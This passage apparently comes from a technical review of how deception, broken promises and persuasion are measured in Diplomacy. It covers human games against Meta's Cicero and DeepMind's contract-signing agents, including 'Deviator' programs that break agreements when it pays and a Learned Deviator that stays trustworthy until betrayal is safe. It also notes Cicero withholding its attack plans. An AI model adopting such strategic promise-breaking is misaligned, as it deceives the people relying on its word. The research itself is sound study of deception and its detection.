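Agreement was high for apologies and compliments, while expressions of personal thoughts were harder to judge. But apologies and compliments are rare, so in a sample of 128 messages, much of the agreement about apologies must come from messages that clearly contained none. The sample is therefore a limited test of whether the model recognises an apology when there is one.

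Li and colleagues then had Qwen3-8B label all 4,000 of their webDiplomacy games. All eight tactics correlated with larger gains in supply centres over the same year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, and the other seven ranged from 0.13 to 0.20. Programs using the labels predicted gains with about 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common outcome. The correlations are partly explained by some players writing more, since longer conversations contain more of every tactic. When Li and colleagues controlled for the amount of text, discussing moves and building rapport still correlated with gains, but reasoning, reassurance and sharing information correlated with losses. Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers who held the same number of centres, most clearly at five and six centres. Good negotiation may have helped them win, or they may have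 been more committed players who wrote more and planned their moves more carefully.

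## Plans recorded before negotiation begins

In the webDiplomacy games that Li and colleagues studied, players who discussed moves more tended to gain more supply centres. Nobody can tell from those games whether the discussion changed anyone's orders, because webDiplomacy doesn't record what players planned before they talked. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded players' plans before negotiation in 24 games between people and Cicero.

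### Plan, promise and order

Each turn, before anyone could send a message, the human players typed in the orders they planned to give. They then had ten minutes to negotiate. They marked each message they sent as truthful, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as truthful or a lie. When time ran out, their final orders took effect. A game usually ended after fourteen turns, or about three hours, and each player earned at least $70.

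Two to four people took part in each game, and Cicero played the remaining powers. Over the 24 games, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The researchers recruited the players from Diplomacy forums and told them they would face a program, but not which powers it was playing.

This produces three records of the same turn: what a player planned, promised and ordered. Wongkamjan and colleagues use them to define two measures, each for a single action mentioned in a message.

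A *broken commitment* compares a speaker's promise with the speaker's own orders. If *a* is the action promised and A_final is the set of orders the speaker finally submits, then

BC = 1 if a ∉ A_final, and 0 otherwise.

The symbol ∉ means "is not in", so BC is 1 when the promised action is missing from the final orders. A player who agrees to someone else's proposal has promised to carry it out.

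*Persuasion* compares a speaker's suggestion with the listener's orders. Here *a* is the action suggested, A_plan is the listener's pre-negotiation plan and A_final is the listener's final orders:

Per = 1 if a ∈ A_final and a ∉ A_plan, and 0 otherwise.

The speaker has persuaded the listener if the suggested action is in the final orders but was not in the plan.

In the Scandinavian turn, England suggests that Germany move its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden, and Germany agrees. The table shows both formulas applied to five versions of that turn.

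| Germany's plan | Germany's final order | BC (Germany) | Per (England) | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Sweden | 0 | 0 | Germany was going there anyway |
| North Sea | Sweden | 0 | 1 | The talks changed Germany's plan |
| Norway | Norway | 1 | 0 | Germany never meant to keep the bargain |
| Sweden | Norway | 1 | 0 | Germany agreed sincerely, then changed its mind |
| North Sea | Denmark | 1 | 0 | Unclear: Germany dropped its first plan, but may or may not have meant to go to Sweden |

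Without the recorded plans, a researcher couldn't tell whether England persuaded Germany to move to Sweden or Germany was already going there, or whether Germany planned an attack on Norway or decided on it late. Even a plan to attack Norway doesn't prove that Germany lied, because Germany might sincerely accept England's offer and then return to its original plan a few minutes before the deadline. But a betrayal that matches the plan is better evidence of a lie than one that contradicts it.

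Only the persuasion formula uses the plan recorded before negotiation. The broken-commitment value (BC) is 1 whether Germany lied or changed its mind, so a count of broken commitments includes both. To separate lies from changes of mind, a researcher has to check the plans or the truthfulness labels.

### Honest changes, vague promises and unneeded advice

Suppose Germany planned to go to Sweden, promised to do so, and turned back to Denmark only when France threatened it. BC would be 1, even if Germany warned England in time for England to use its fleet elsewhere, because the formula has no term for a withdrawn promise.

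Changes of mind may account for many of the broken promises in these games. France, for example, agreed to keep its units out of Burgundy, marked the message as truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. England said it was holding London, marked that as truthful, and then moved its army from London to Edinburgh. Experts read 1,611 messages that people sent in four of the games and judged 16 to be lies, but the senders had marked only 3 of those 16 as lies. Some of the other 13 may be lies that the sender mislabelled in a hurry, but senders often seem to mean the promises they later break.

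The senders also marked 72 lies that the experts did not recognise. Some were probably about things that the orders couldn't confirm or refute, such as how a player felt about an ally. In one game Turkey proposed an alliance to Italy, and the human playing Italy replied deceptively that Italy was open to working together against Austria. The formula can't detect this lie because Italy promised no particular move, so there is no *a* to look for in its orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues write that people often lie about relationships, and leave the problem to later work.

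If Germany already planned to move to Sweden, Per is 0 and England gets no credit for suggesting it. If Germany planned to enter the North Sea but switched to Sweden after England suggested it, Per is 1, even if Germany would have thought of Sweden by itself during the ten minutes of talks. If France and England both suggested Sweden, each gets full credit for the same change. The formula shows that a player's orders moved towards a suggestion, but proving that the suggestion caused the move would require a comparison with similar turns in which nobody made the suggestion.

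The formula also misses some real influence. If Germany planned to go to Sweden, began to doubt the idea, and went only because England reassured it, Per is 0. Per is also 0 if England persuaded Germany in Spring and Germany therefore included the move in its Fall plan, because a plan made before the Fall talks already reflects the Spring ones. A player who sees a suggested attack and finds a better one has also been influenced, but the suggested attack never appears in the final orders. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) describes a dozen games in which Cicero gave human players advice based on their own intentions, and reports that reading the advice could help even players who didn't follow it.

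### Turning messages into moves

Wongkamjan and colleagues used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) to turn the players' English into the game's notation. AMR represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph, in which points stand for events and things, and labelled links show how they are related, such as who does something and where.

England's promise "I will support you there" becomes a graph with a supporting event at the top. One link leads to the supporter, England's fleet in Norway. Another leads to the event it supports, the German fleet's move from the Skagerrak to Sweden. The promise doesn't name the fleets or places, but the annotators could fill them in because they also saw the season, the positions on the map and who had written the message.

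Diplomacy programs already had an artificial language for negotiation, DAIDE, but it requires every detail of an order in a fixed position. An AMR graph can leave out details that a player doesn't state, such as whose unit is in Bulgaria when a player writes "just bumping Bulgaria from Romania". Wongkamjan and colleagues took the main concepts from DAIDE, such as allying and moving, and added others, including betraying, threatening and warning.

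Annotators labeled 8,878 utterances, ranging from single words to several sentences, from the games that Peskov and colleagues had published. They left about half (4,412) with an empty graph, because remarks such as "Lemme think about your idea" describe no move. Another 3,306 were relevant but omitted a detail such as the type or location of a unit, and 562 were agreements that didn't state what the player was agreeing to. Only 598, or 7%, contained all the information, so a program that extracts promises from Diplomacy messages must usually infer what the players left out.

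The researchers trained a parser, a program that turns sentences into graphs, on these examples. They scored it with SMATCH, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a program's graph matches a human's. A parser trained only on general English scored 22.8, and training it on Diplomacy messages raised the score to 61.9. Adding information about who was writing to whom raised it to 65.4, and replacing pronouns with country names and abbreviations with full place names raised it to 66.6.

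With a score of 66.6, the parser still makes errors that can change the meaning of a promise. Turkey offered Italy a deal if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy answered, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged." The parser parsed this as a promise to move to Serbia. Italy didn't move there, so the detector flagged a broken promise that Italy had never made. For short replies such as "Sure", the parser sometimes produces a move that nobody mentioned. The detector also looks back only one message, so it misses agreements made over a longer exchange. In one such exchange, France and Germany agreed to keep units away from their border, and Germany then moved into the Ruhr.

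A better parser would fix only some of these problems. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues used the same kind of translation in a program to detect lies. The program's precision was high, but it found only 19 of the 80 lies in its test. Of the 61 it missed, 41 contained no proposal that could be turned into moves. Correcting the translations of the other 20 by hand raised the number found to about 24.

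The same study also tried the program on Meta's larger collection of games, which has no truthfulness labels. Human reviewers compared the proposals in the flagged messages with the senders' final orders and agreed with about 73% of the flags. By that test, though, a sender who changed their mind also counts as deceptive.

### Broken commitments and persuasion in 24 games

The players and Cicero exchanged 27,665 messages. Cicero sent 20,270 of them, or about 205 per seat, and people sent 7,395, or about 107 per seat. The table gives the main results by sender and recipient. (Its message counts add up to 41 more than the total that Wongkamjan and colleagues report, which is too few to affect the percentages.)

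| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments flagged | Share of messages | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The evidence on broken commitments is weaker than the table suggests, because the detector makes many mistakes. When experts checked 4,792 messages, they found that the detector had flagged 39, 20 of them correctly, and had missed 8 other broken commitments. That gives the precision of 0.51 and recall of 0.71 mentioned earlier. If the same rates hold in all 24 games, about 117 of the 228 flagged commitments were broken, and the detector missed about 47 more. The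 true total would be around 164, so the counts in the table would be roughly 40% too high.

The comparison between people and Cicero would still hold after this correction if the detector made errors equally often on both, but its error rates may differ. It wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the honest messages in the check, and the gap between Cicero's rate towards humans and the human rate towards Cicero is about 0.5 percentage points. If people's abbreviations and one-word replies cause parsing errors more often than Cicero's messages do, false alarms could account for much of that gap.

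Dividing by the number of messages also favours players who send more of them. People broke 98 flagged commitments in 69 seats (1.4 per seat) and Cicero broke 130 in 99 seats (1.3 per seat), so they broke their word about equally often per game. Cicero's lower rate per message comes mostly from sending almost twice as many messages. Dividing by the number of promises would be better than either measure, since players can break only the promises they have made.

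The persuasion detector was more accurate, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72, so its counts are probably about 11% too low. Both people and Cicero made a suggestion in about 8% of their messages. At that rate, people made roughly 180 suggestions to each other, and fewer than 40 succeeded. The difference between 21.1% and 10.9% is large but has more than one possible explanation.

People may have argued better than Cicero. Players may also have been reluctant to take advice from a program, whatever it wrote. They guessed throughout each game which opponents were Cicero, and by the end their guesses reached an average F1 score of 0.81, on a scale of 0 to 1. Cicero also won 20 of the 24 games, and people have good reason to be wary of advice from the likely winner. (Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that tactics explain its success more than communication does, based on 180 further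 games that Cicero played against itself.) Finally, if Cicero more often suggested moves that people already planned to make, its success rate would be lower even though they did what it asked.

Human players labeled 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, although the detector flagged proportionally fewer broken commitments by Cicero than by people. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players. Cicero didn't label its own messages, so there is no way to count how many of these suspicions were correct.

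People's suspicions about each other can be checked, and they were little better than guesses. People told each other 45 lies. Recipients marked 162 messages as lies, but only 5 of those were. Marking 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies, and with so few cases the difference could easily be luck. In the games run by Peskov and colleagues, recipients caught about a fifth of the lies.

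People lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often as to each other. Of the messages people sent to Cicero, 5.3% were lies (273 messages), compared with 2.0% of those they sent to each other (45 messages). Wongkamjan and colleagues give the lies as shares of all the messages people sent, 3.7% and 0.6%. Those figures differ by a factor of about six because people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge.

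### A logged state and a typed answer

The study treats a person's plan and Cicero's plan as the same kind of record, but the researchers obtained them differently. They asked people for their plans. Cicero chooses a set of moves and then writes messages to fit them, and the researchers copied those moves from its log.

The log records something that shaped Cicero's messages, so it avoids two problems with the plans that players typed in, which are self-reports. The typed plans were private, so players had no reason to use them to mislead opponents, but they may not have thought hard about moves that they expected to change in the next ten minutes. A rushed player might enter something obvious and work out the real plan later, and every suggestion that matched the real plan would then count as persuasion. Typing in a plan may also have made some players more attached to it, which would lower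 the count.

Cicero keeps updating its planned orders during a turn, so its plan is comparable to a person's only if it was logged before the turn's first message. A later entry could already include a move that another player had talked Cicero into, and the formula would give that player no credit. This might be one reason Cicero appears so hard to persuade.

The dataset contains 1,328 plans from people and 2,632 from Cicero. Both totals exceed one plan per seat per turn in fourteen-turn games, so anyone reusing the data should check what a single entry covers.

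### Agreements that need no parsing

Researchers can avoid translation errors if the players make promises that a computer can check. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles et al., 2022) describes Diplomacy programs from the AI company DeepMind that negotiate by signing contracts. A contract between players *i* and *j* is a pair of sets, (R_i, R_j). R_i contains every complete set of orders that player *i* may still submit next turn, and R_j does the same for player *j*. Player *i* breaks the contract by submitting a set of orders that is not in R_i.

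Under such a contract, Germany's promise to England would be the set of all German orders that include the fleet's move to Sweden. Checking whether Germany's actual orders are in that set gives the same answer as the formula for a broken commitment, but it needs no parser and so produces no false alarms.

Contracts can also cover promises that don't name a specific move. Under the "peace" contract that Kramár and colleagues used, neither player may try to enter a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. This is close to what people mean by an alliance, and the computer can check it because the contract lists what the players may not do. However, the programs can't explain, threaten or apologise, which leaves out most of what people talk about, and each contract covers only the next turn.

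In games with binding contracts, programs that could sign them won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that couldn't communicate. Kramár and colleagues then made the contracts non-binding and introduced two kinds of program that break them. A "Simple Deviator" signs a contract and then chooses its orders as if it hadn't, so it breaks the contract only when its usual choice falls outside it. A "Conditional Deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the contract and breaks it whenever it expects to gain by doing so. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their contracts.

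The two deviators can leave identical records, in which a player signs a contract and then gives orders that violate it. One deviator ignored its promise and the other exploited its partner's trust, but only someone who has seen their code can tell them apart. Even a perfect record of promises and orders therefore doesn't reveal why a player broke a promise.

Kramár and colleagues also tested programs that punish a contract-breaker by trying to lower its chances of winning for the rest of the game. When most players did this, Conditional Deviators won less often than the others. The researchers then tuned a "Learned Deviator" to do as well as possible against six punishing opponents. It keeps every contract until the gain from breaking one is large and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. It honoured 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts, depending on the contract type, and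 won slightly more often than its opponents, by at most 1.7%. When it broke a peace contract, it waited until turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. Until it breaks a contract, it follows the same rules as a program that never does, so its earlier promises and orders would not distinguish it from an honest player.

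## How Cicero defined and labelled the intent of a message

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* defines a message's "intent" as the set of orders attached to it, which stands for the moves the sender had in mind. Meta's researchers needed these labels because a language model trained only to imitate the messages would write plausible Diplomacy talk unconnected with Cicero's own plans. The webDiplomacy players had not recorded their plans, so the researchers had a program attach a set of orders to every message in the training data. They then trained the language model to write the message that went with the orders. During a game, Cicero's planning program could choose the orders and the language model would put them into English.

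### If the talking stopped here

A message has intent *z* if *z* is the set of actions that its sender and recipient will most likely take "if no further dialogue occurs after the message is received". In symbols, for a message from player A to player B at time *t*,

z = argmax P(a_A, a_B | board, messages up to t, no messages after t)

where a_A and a_B are the two players' actions and "argmax" picks the most probable pair. The definition covers the current turn and several future ones. In practice the labels run through the next turn of movement, so a Spring message gets orders for Spring and Fall, and a Fall message gets orders for Fall, the winter builds and the following Spring.

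The definition is counterfactual for every message except the last one of a turn. Suppose England offers to support Germany into Sweden two minutes into a ten-minute negotiation. The intent of that offer is whatever England and Germany would most likely have ordered if the talks had ended there. But Germany then hears from France and Russia, and the log contains only the orders given after all of those conversations.

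*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a message intent as an approximation of what a message communicates. It also differs from the sender's intention, because half of it concerns the recipient, who may not have decided anything yet, and the other half is a forecast of the sender's orders, not a record of the sender's plan.

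### The trouble with final orders

The players' final orders would have been the simplest labels, but the researchers rejected them because senders may lie or change their minds. Suppose Germany promises to go to Sweden and then orders an attack on Norway. A language model trained on such pairs of messages and orders would learn to write "I'll go to Sweden" when given a plan to attack Norway. With enough mismatched pairs, the orders would also have less influence on its messages, and the planning program would lose control of what Cicero wrote.

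The researchers wanted labels that matched the content of each message, so that the language model would learn to write messages that reflected the orders. In a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, a member of the Cicero team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero always gave the language model the action it actually intended to take. Cicero might still withhold details from a player it planned to attack.

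### Predicting orders from talk

To produce the labels, the researchers trained a model to predict a player's orders from the board and the conversation. They started with BART-large, a general-purpose language model that turns one text into another, and trained it first to write Diplomacy messages and then to write orders. Its input was a text description of the position, earlier orders, messages, draw votes, game settings and the player's skill rating. Its output was a list such as Italy's orders for Fall 1901 (armies in Apulia and Venice hold, the fleet in the Ionian Sea moves to Tunis), followed by a new fleet in Naples that winter and the orders for Spring 1902. The input had a maximum length, which the team said on Reddit typically left room for only a few turns of dialogue, so a promise from two years earlier could be missing.

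The model learned from final orders, which the researchers had rejected as labels. This works better than it sounds because the model learns what people usually do after a given kind of conversation, and people usually do what they said they would. If one player lies as Germany about Sweden, that has little effect on the model's prediction for the next Germany player who makes the same promise.

The researchers also tried to remove the worst lies from the training data. They had no truthfulness labels, so they calculated how likely the victims were to complain. For a turn *t* with position s_t and dialogue D_t, the lie score is

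L(s_t, D_t) = max over i, j of Σ P_{i→j}(m | s_{t+1}, D_t), summed over m in M

M is a list of complaints such as "you lied to me last turn". P_{i→j}(m | s_{t+1}, D_t) is the probability that player *i* sends complaint *m* to player *j* at the start of the next turn, given the new position and the players' earlier messages. A separate language model, trained without intents, supplied these probabilities. If Germany promises to go to Sweden but attacks Norway, a complaint from England becomes more likely and the score rises. The researchers dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

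This filter also catches honest changes of mind that annoy the other player, which does no harm here because the words and the orders fail to match either way. More seriously, it misses lies that the victim never discovers, and it probably missed many others. If webDiplomacy players lied in about 5% of their messages, as the players in Peskov and colleagues' games did, an average game with dialogue would contain about 16 lies. The filter could then catch them all only if they fell within one turn in twenty. The researchers used the score only to clean the training data. According to MetaAI_Official, the finished program did not explicitly try to detect deception.

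With the trained model, they labelled a message from England to Germany as follows:

1. Remove every message sent after it.
2. To predict England's orders, keep all the messages England has sent or received. To predict Germany's, keep only those between England and Germany.
3. Add two invented messages at the end, one from each player to the other: "I've entered those orders."
4. Predict each player's orders through the next turn of movement, and combine the two predictions into one label.

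Removing the later messages keeps later changes of plan from affecting the label. The invented messages make the model predict orders as if the two players had just reached an agreement. The restricted history makes it predict Germany's orders as if Germany were coordinating only with England.

In an example from *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, England asks whether France wants the English fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. France declines because its army in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. The label for England's opening question shows the French army staying in Belgium with English support. France rejected this plan in its next message, so the final orders would not have included it.

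The invented messages work because the model treats talk of an agreement as evidence that one exists, which also makes models of this kind easy to fool. Brown and colleagues describe a position in which a similar model gives a 94% probability that England will convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium. England had agreed to nothing of the sort, but the model now gives Belgium 85%. As Meta AI explains, such messages appear in the training data only when the players had really reached an agreement. (Cicero used a model like this to predict its opponents' moves, with a planning step to guard against such tricks.)

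The procedure also departs from the definition. Suppose England asks Germany to leave Denmark undefended while French fleets are nearby. Germany would almost certainly refuse, so if the talks stopped there, its fleet in Denmark would most likely stay, and under the definition the message's intent would include the fleet staying. But the procedure adds a message in which Germany confirms the orders, so the label probably shows the fleet leaving. In such cases the label describes what the sender proposed, whether or not the recipient would have accepted.

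### Checking the labels

The researchers listed by hand the orders mentioned in 194 messages and counted how often the predictions contained them. For example, the prediction for "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" had to include the army in Munich moving to Burgundy. The table shows the result as they added each part of the method.

| Method | Predictions containing the hand-labelled orders |
|---|---|
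| Basic order-prediction model | 77% |
| Plus earlier training on writing messages | 87% |
| Plus invented agreement messages | 93% |
| Plus removal of the turns with the highest lie scores | 97% |

The lie filter accounts for the last four points, or about eight messages. The 97% figure is good evidence that the labels match messages that name a move. But Wongkamjan and colleagues' annotators found no move in about half of the utterances they read, and a test built on hand-written orders does not measure how the labels handle such utterances.

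It also doesn't penalize extra orders, and each label contains many. In an invented training example, Turkey asks Austria for support into the Ionian Sea because it "can't have italy in the AEG", meaning the Aegean. Only two of the nine orders the two players plan for that turn concern the request: the Turkish fleet's move and the Austrian fleet's support. The others include an Austrian army's move from Vienna to Galicia, which the message doesn't mention. The orders also leave out Turkey's reason for asking, which is the best clue to its aim.

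In a second check, two expert players selected 126 interesting situations from human games and rated messages from three versions of the finished language model. Both experts were among the paper's authors, but they didn't know which version had written each message.

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
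| Conversation and game state | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| Conversation, game state and intents | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

Adding intents raised the number of messages consistent with the plan from 105 to 117. Even the version given neither the board nor the plan scored 76%, presumably because a vague message rarely contradicts anything. The gain from intents suggests that the model learned a real connection between orders and words from the labels, but it is only indirect evidence that any particular label was right.

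Intents also slightly improved the model's predictions of what people wrote. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each piece of text, fell 3%, from 7.94 to 7.70. Some improvement was to be expected, since the program that made each label had the message as input. The small size of the fall suggests that the orders explain little of a message's wording beyond what the board and conversation already explain.

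Cicero's message filter was a harder test of order prediction, which it used to find messages that contradicted Cicero's plan. It removed a message if adding it to the conversation made Cicero's intended action noticeably less probable. Annotators had found 20 contradictions among 1,013 messages from an early version of the program. Brown and colleagues report that the filter caught 13 of them (65%) but also removed nearly 240 of the other messages (24%). They accepted the false alarms because Cicero could write another message. An error rate this high would be a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know whether a particular message matches its sender's plan.

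### Messages that don't fit

A pair of order lists suits a message like "support me into Sweden". The table applies the same format to five other messages that England and Germany might exchange in the Scandinavian turn. The labels are what the procedure would probably produce, not recorded outputs.

| Message | Probable label | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Bluff.* Germany plans to attack Norway but promises to go to Sweden | Germany enters Sweden with English support | The attack on Norway |
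| *Threat.* Germany will attack Norway if England enters Denmark | England stays out of Denmark and Germany doesn't attack | The attack and its condition |
| *Question.* England asks where the German fleet is going | A best guess at both players' orders | England's wish to find out |
| *Gossip.* England says France is about to enter Denmark | Perhaps Germany defends Denmark | The French move |
| *Trust.* Germany says England is the only player it believes | Perhaps the two keep cooperating | Germany's opinion of England |

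The bluff fits the format easily because a bluff has to sound like an ordinary proposal. The threat fits only in part, because it describes two possible futures and the label can record only one. Since the procedure assumes agreement, the label would probably record the future in which England gives way, so the threat would get the same label as a polite request to stay out of Denmark.

Some questions, like the one about Munich and Burgundy, are really proposals, and orders can represent them well. A question that only asks for information doesn't translate naturally into orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues' annotators could give such a message an empty graph, but Cicero's procedure produces orders for every message, so the question's label looks as complete as any other.

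Gossip and remarks about trust don't fit either, though both may affect the predicted orders. A warning about France could make a German move to Denmark more likely, but so could a direct request to defend Denmark, and the label would not distinguish between them. A remark about trust may matter most two years later, long after the last turn covered by its label. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* acknowledges that Cicero didn't model how its messages might affect a relationship over the course of a game.

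The researchers considered richer intents, such as having a message focus on some of the planned actions, including a third player's actions, or specifying a tone. They decided against these because richer intents are harder to identify in human messages, harder for the planning program to choose, and more likely to give the language model instructions unlike anything in its training. Even plain orders sometimes caused this last problem. People rarely tell their victims about an attack, so the training data had few examples of what to write to a player while planning to attack them.

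Orders were also practical because the planning program already worked with them, and a language model that received legal, sensible orders didn't have to learn the rules or the strategy itself. The researchers accept that the format limited Cicero's control over asking questions, explaining its actions and revealing information strategically. That was a reasonable trade-off for a program that played well, but the format leaves out much of what an observer would use to work out a player's aims.

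### Whether the labels count as ground truth

These labels might seem suitable as correct answers for testing another AI system. They closely match what messages propose, at least when a message names a move. Unlike final orders, they aren't affected by anything that happens later in the turn. And because most messages are sincere, the plan a message appears to express is often the sender's real plan, so the label will often be right about the sender's intention as well.

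A model made the labels, so a system that agrees with them may only be repeating that model's mistakes. The researchers also designed the procedure to label the intent a sincere speaker would have. They removed the turns most likely to contain lies and added messages in which both players confirm the deal. If Germany promises Sweden while planning to attack Norway, the procedure is meant to produce the label "Sweden."

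Sometimes a message does not reveal the plan behind it. To show how intents affect dialogue, the researchers gave the language model three different plans for England in the same position. Under two of them, it wrote exactly the same message to Russia, asking whether Russia minded an English army in Norway. In one of those two plans, England was also moving into the Barents Sea to threaten Russia. A person or program labelling that message alone would have to guess which of the two plans England had.

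The labels are therefore a reasonable record of what a message proposes, but not of what its sender plans to do. Using them to score predictions of the sender's plans would penalise a system for detecting lies. A system that correctly predicted Germany's attack on Norway would score lower than one that believed Germany's promise.

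## How Cicero predicted the other players' moves

Cicero predicted each player's moves by combining a model's prediction, based on the board and the conversation, with an estimate of what each move would gain the player who made it. It needed the estimate because promises could be false and the conversation could mislead the model. Russia fooled such a model simply by thanking England for a convoy that England had never offered.

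### Weighing a promise against temptation

The researchers call the method piKL. It assumes that each player wants to do well in the game but also tends to play as people usually would in that position, after that conversation. A *policy* is a probability distribution over the actions a player might take, and the *anchor policy* is the one that the order-prediction model gives. For a player with policy π and anchor policy τ, piKL assumes that the player maximises

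U = expected value of π − λ × D_KL(π ‖ τ)

The expected value is the share of the final score that the player can expect, from 0 to 1. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy departs from the anchor, and it is 0 when the two are the same. The anchor strength λ (lambda) sets how heavily a departure counts. The best compromise gives each action *a* a probability

P(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

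where Q(a) is the action's expected value given what the other players are likely to do, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose that Cicero is playing England in the Scandinavian turn, and Germany has just promised to move its fleet to Sweden. Germany also has a fleet in the North Sea that could support an attack on Norway. The anchor policy, which takes the promise into account, gives the move to Sweden a probability of 0.8 and the attack on Norway 0.2. Moving to Sweden is worth 0.10 to Germany, and attacking Norway is worth 0.20. With λ at 0.1, Sweden gets a weight of 0.8 × e¹, or about 2.17, and Norway gets 0.2 × e², or about 1.48. Sweden has about 60% of the total weight, so Cicero predicts a 60% chance that Germany will keep its promise.

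The table repeats the calculation for three values of λ. It also shows the prediction before the promise, assuming the anchor policy gave each move a probability of 0.5 at that point.

| λ | Chance of Sweden before the promise | Chance of Sweden after the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 60% |
| 0.03 | 3% | 12% |

In every row, the promise multiplies the odds that Germany moves to Sweden by four. But when λ is 0.03, the extra value of attacking multiplies the odds that Germany moves to Norway by 28, so Cicero would still expect an attack. If the attack were worth no more to Germany than the move to Sweden, the prediction after the promise would be 80% for any λ. The promise therefore changes Cicero's prediction much less when Germany has a strong reason to break it than when it has none.

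This let Cicero discount nonbinding messages without a lie detector. It only had to estimate how likely Germany was to move to Sweden, not decide whether Germany was lying. That estimate is enough for choosing England's orders, but a 12% chance of the move doesn't show whether Germany lied from the start or will give in to temptation at the deadline.

Cicero didn't know how closely a given opponent would stick to the anchor policy, so it used six values of λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3, and treated them as equally likely. Brown and colleagues describe each value as a type of player. Players at the top of the range mostly do what people usually do after such a conversation, while those at the bottom take whatever gains the most. If the values in the example stay fixed, averaging over the six types gives Sweden about 24%. Cicero also raised λ when the position was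 hard to evaluate, and multiplied it by ten on the first turn, when people's openings vary widely.

Cicero used the same six types for every opponent. Its predictions for a Germany that had broken five promises and one that had kept five would differ only through the anchor policy, and only if the model had learned to give less weight to a player's promises after seeing earlier ones broken in the conversation and recent orders. The method also assumes that all players value the same thing, a share of the final score, so it would be worse at predicting a player who attacks out of spite or stays loyal to an ally even when that lowers their own score.

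Brown and colleagues write that planning eliminates the weakness exposed by Russia's false thanks. Under the formula, whether it does depends on how much worse the bad move is for England. Suppose the fooled model assigns 85% probability to the convoy to Belgium and 15% to the convoy to Norway. With λ at 0.03, Norway becomes the likelier prediction only if it is worth at least 0.05 more to England, or five percentage points of the final score. If the two convoys are worth the same, the prediction stays at 85% for Belgium and planning does not correct the effect of the false message.

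### Six separate predictions

In Diplomacy without messages, researchers had run this kind of calculation for all seven players at once. That method doesn't suit private talks. If Cicero is playing Italy and tells Austria that it will move to Venice, France can't adjust its orders in response, because it never saw the message. A single calculation based on everything Cicero knows would predict France's orders as if France had seen it.

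Cicero therefore made a separate prediction for each of its six opponents. To predict Germany's orders while playing England, it would:

1. Compute anchor policies for England and Germany from their shared conversation, the board and recent orders.
2. Narrow each player's options to 35 sets of orders.
3. Choose a set of orders for each of the two players, and fill in orders for the other five using a model that sees no messages.
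4. Estimate how good the resulting position is for England and Germany, and update both policies.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a total of 256 rounds.

The repetition is necessary because the value of Germany's attack depends on what England does, and England's best orders depend on how likely the attack is. Averaging over many rounds lets the two policies adjust to each other.

The list of 35 candidate moves limits how surprising a prediction can be. Half of the initial candidates come from the anchor policy and half from a model trained by self-play, which can find strong moves that people rarely make. But Cicero then kept only the 35 to which the anchor policy gave the highest probability. A betrayal that seemed very unlikely after a friendly conversation could therefore drop off the list, even if the player would gain a lot from it.

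Predicting the six opponents' moves separately also ignores any coordination among them. Brown and colleagues give the example of Germany privately agreeing to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich. Cicero has no access to their choice of province, but it should predict that Germany will support whichever move France makes.

Suppose that Cicero gives each province a 50% chance in both players' orders. If it treats those orders as independent, Germany supports the wrong move half the time. To correct this, Cicero drew 1,000 combinations of orders for its six opponents from the separate predictions, then gave each combination *a* a weight:

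w(a) = P_joint(a) / [P(a₁) × P(a₂) × … × P(a₆)]

The numerator and denominator both come from the model that takes no messages as input. The numerator is the probability it assigns to the six players' whole combination of moves, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the players chose independently. The model was trained on human games in which players had talked, so its predictions reflect the resulting patterns of cooperation even though it was not given the messages.

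Suppose the model estimates that French and German orders match 90% of the time in positions like this one. About 500 of the 1,000 combinations have matching orders, and each gets a weight of 1.8. The other 500 each get a weight of 0.2. Matching orders now account for 900 of the total weight of 1,000, so Cicero predicts that France and Germany are likely to coordinate, although it still can't predict whether they will choose the Ruhr or Munich.

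The correction is based on what players in such positions usually arrange, not on anything France and Germany said in this game. If they had quarrelled in private, Cicero would still expect them to cooperate until their orders showed otherwise. One of Brown and colleagues' tests provides some evidence that the learned patterns are real. A model controlled six players against a single opponent that planned ahead. The six scored 52% when the model chose their orders jointly and 47% when it chose them independently.

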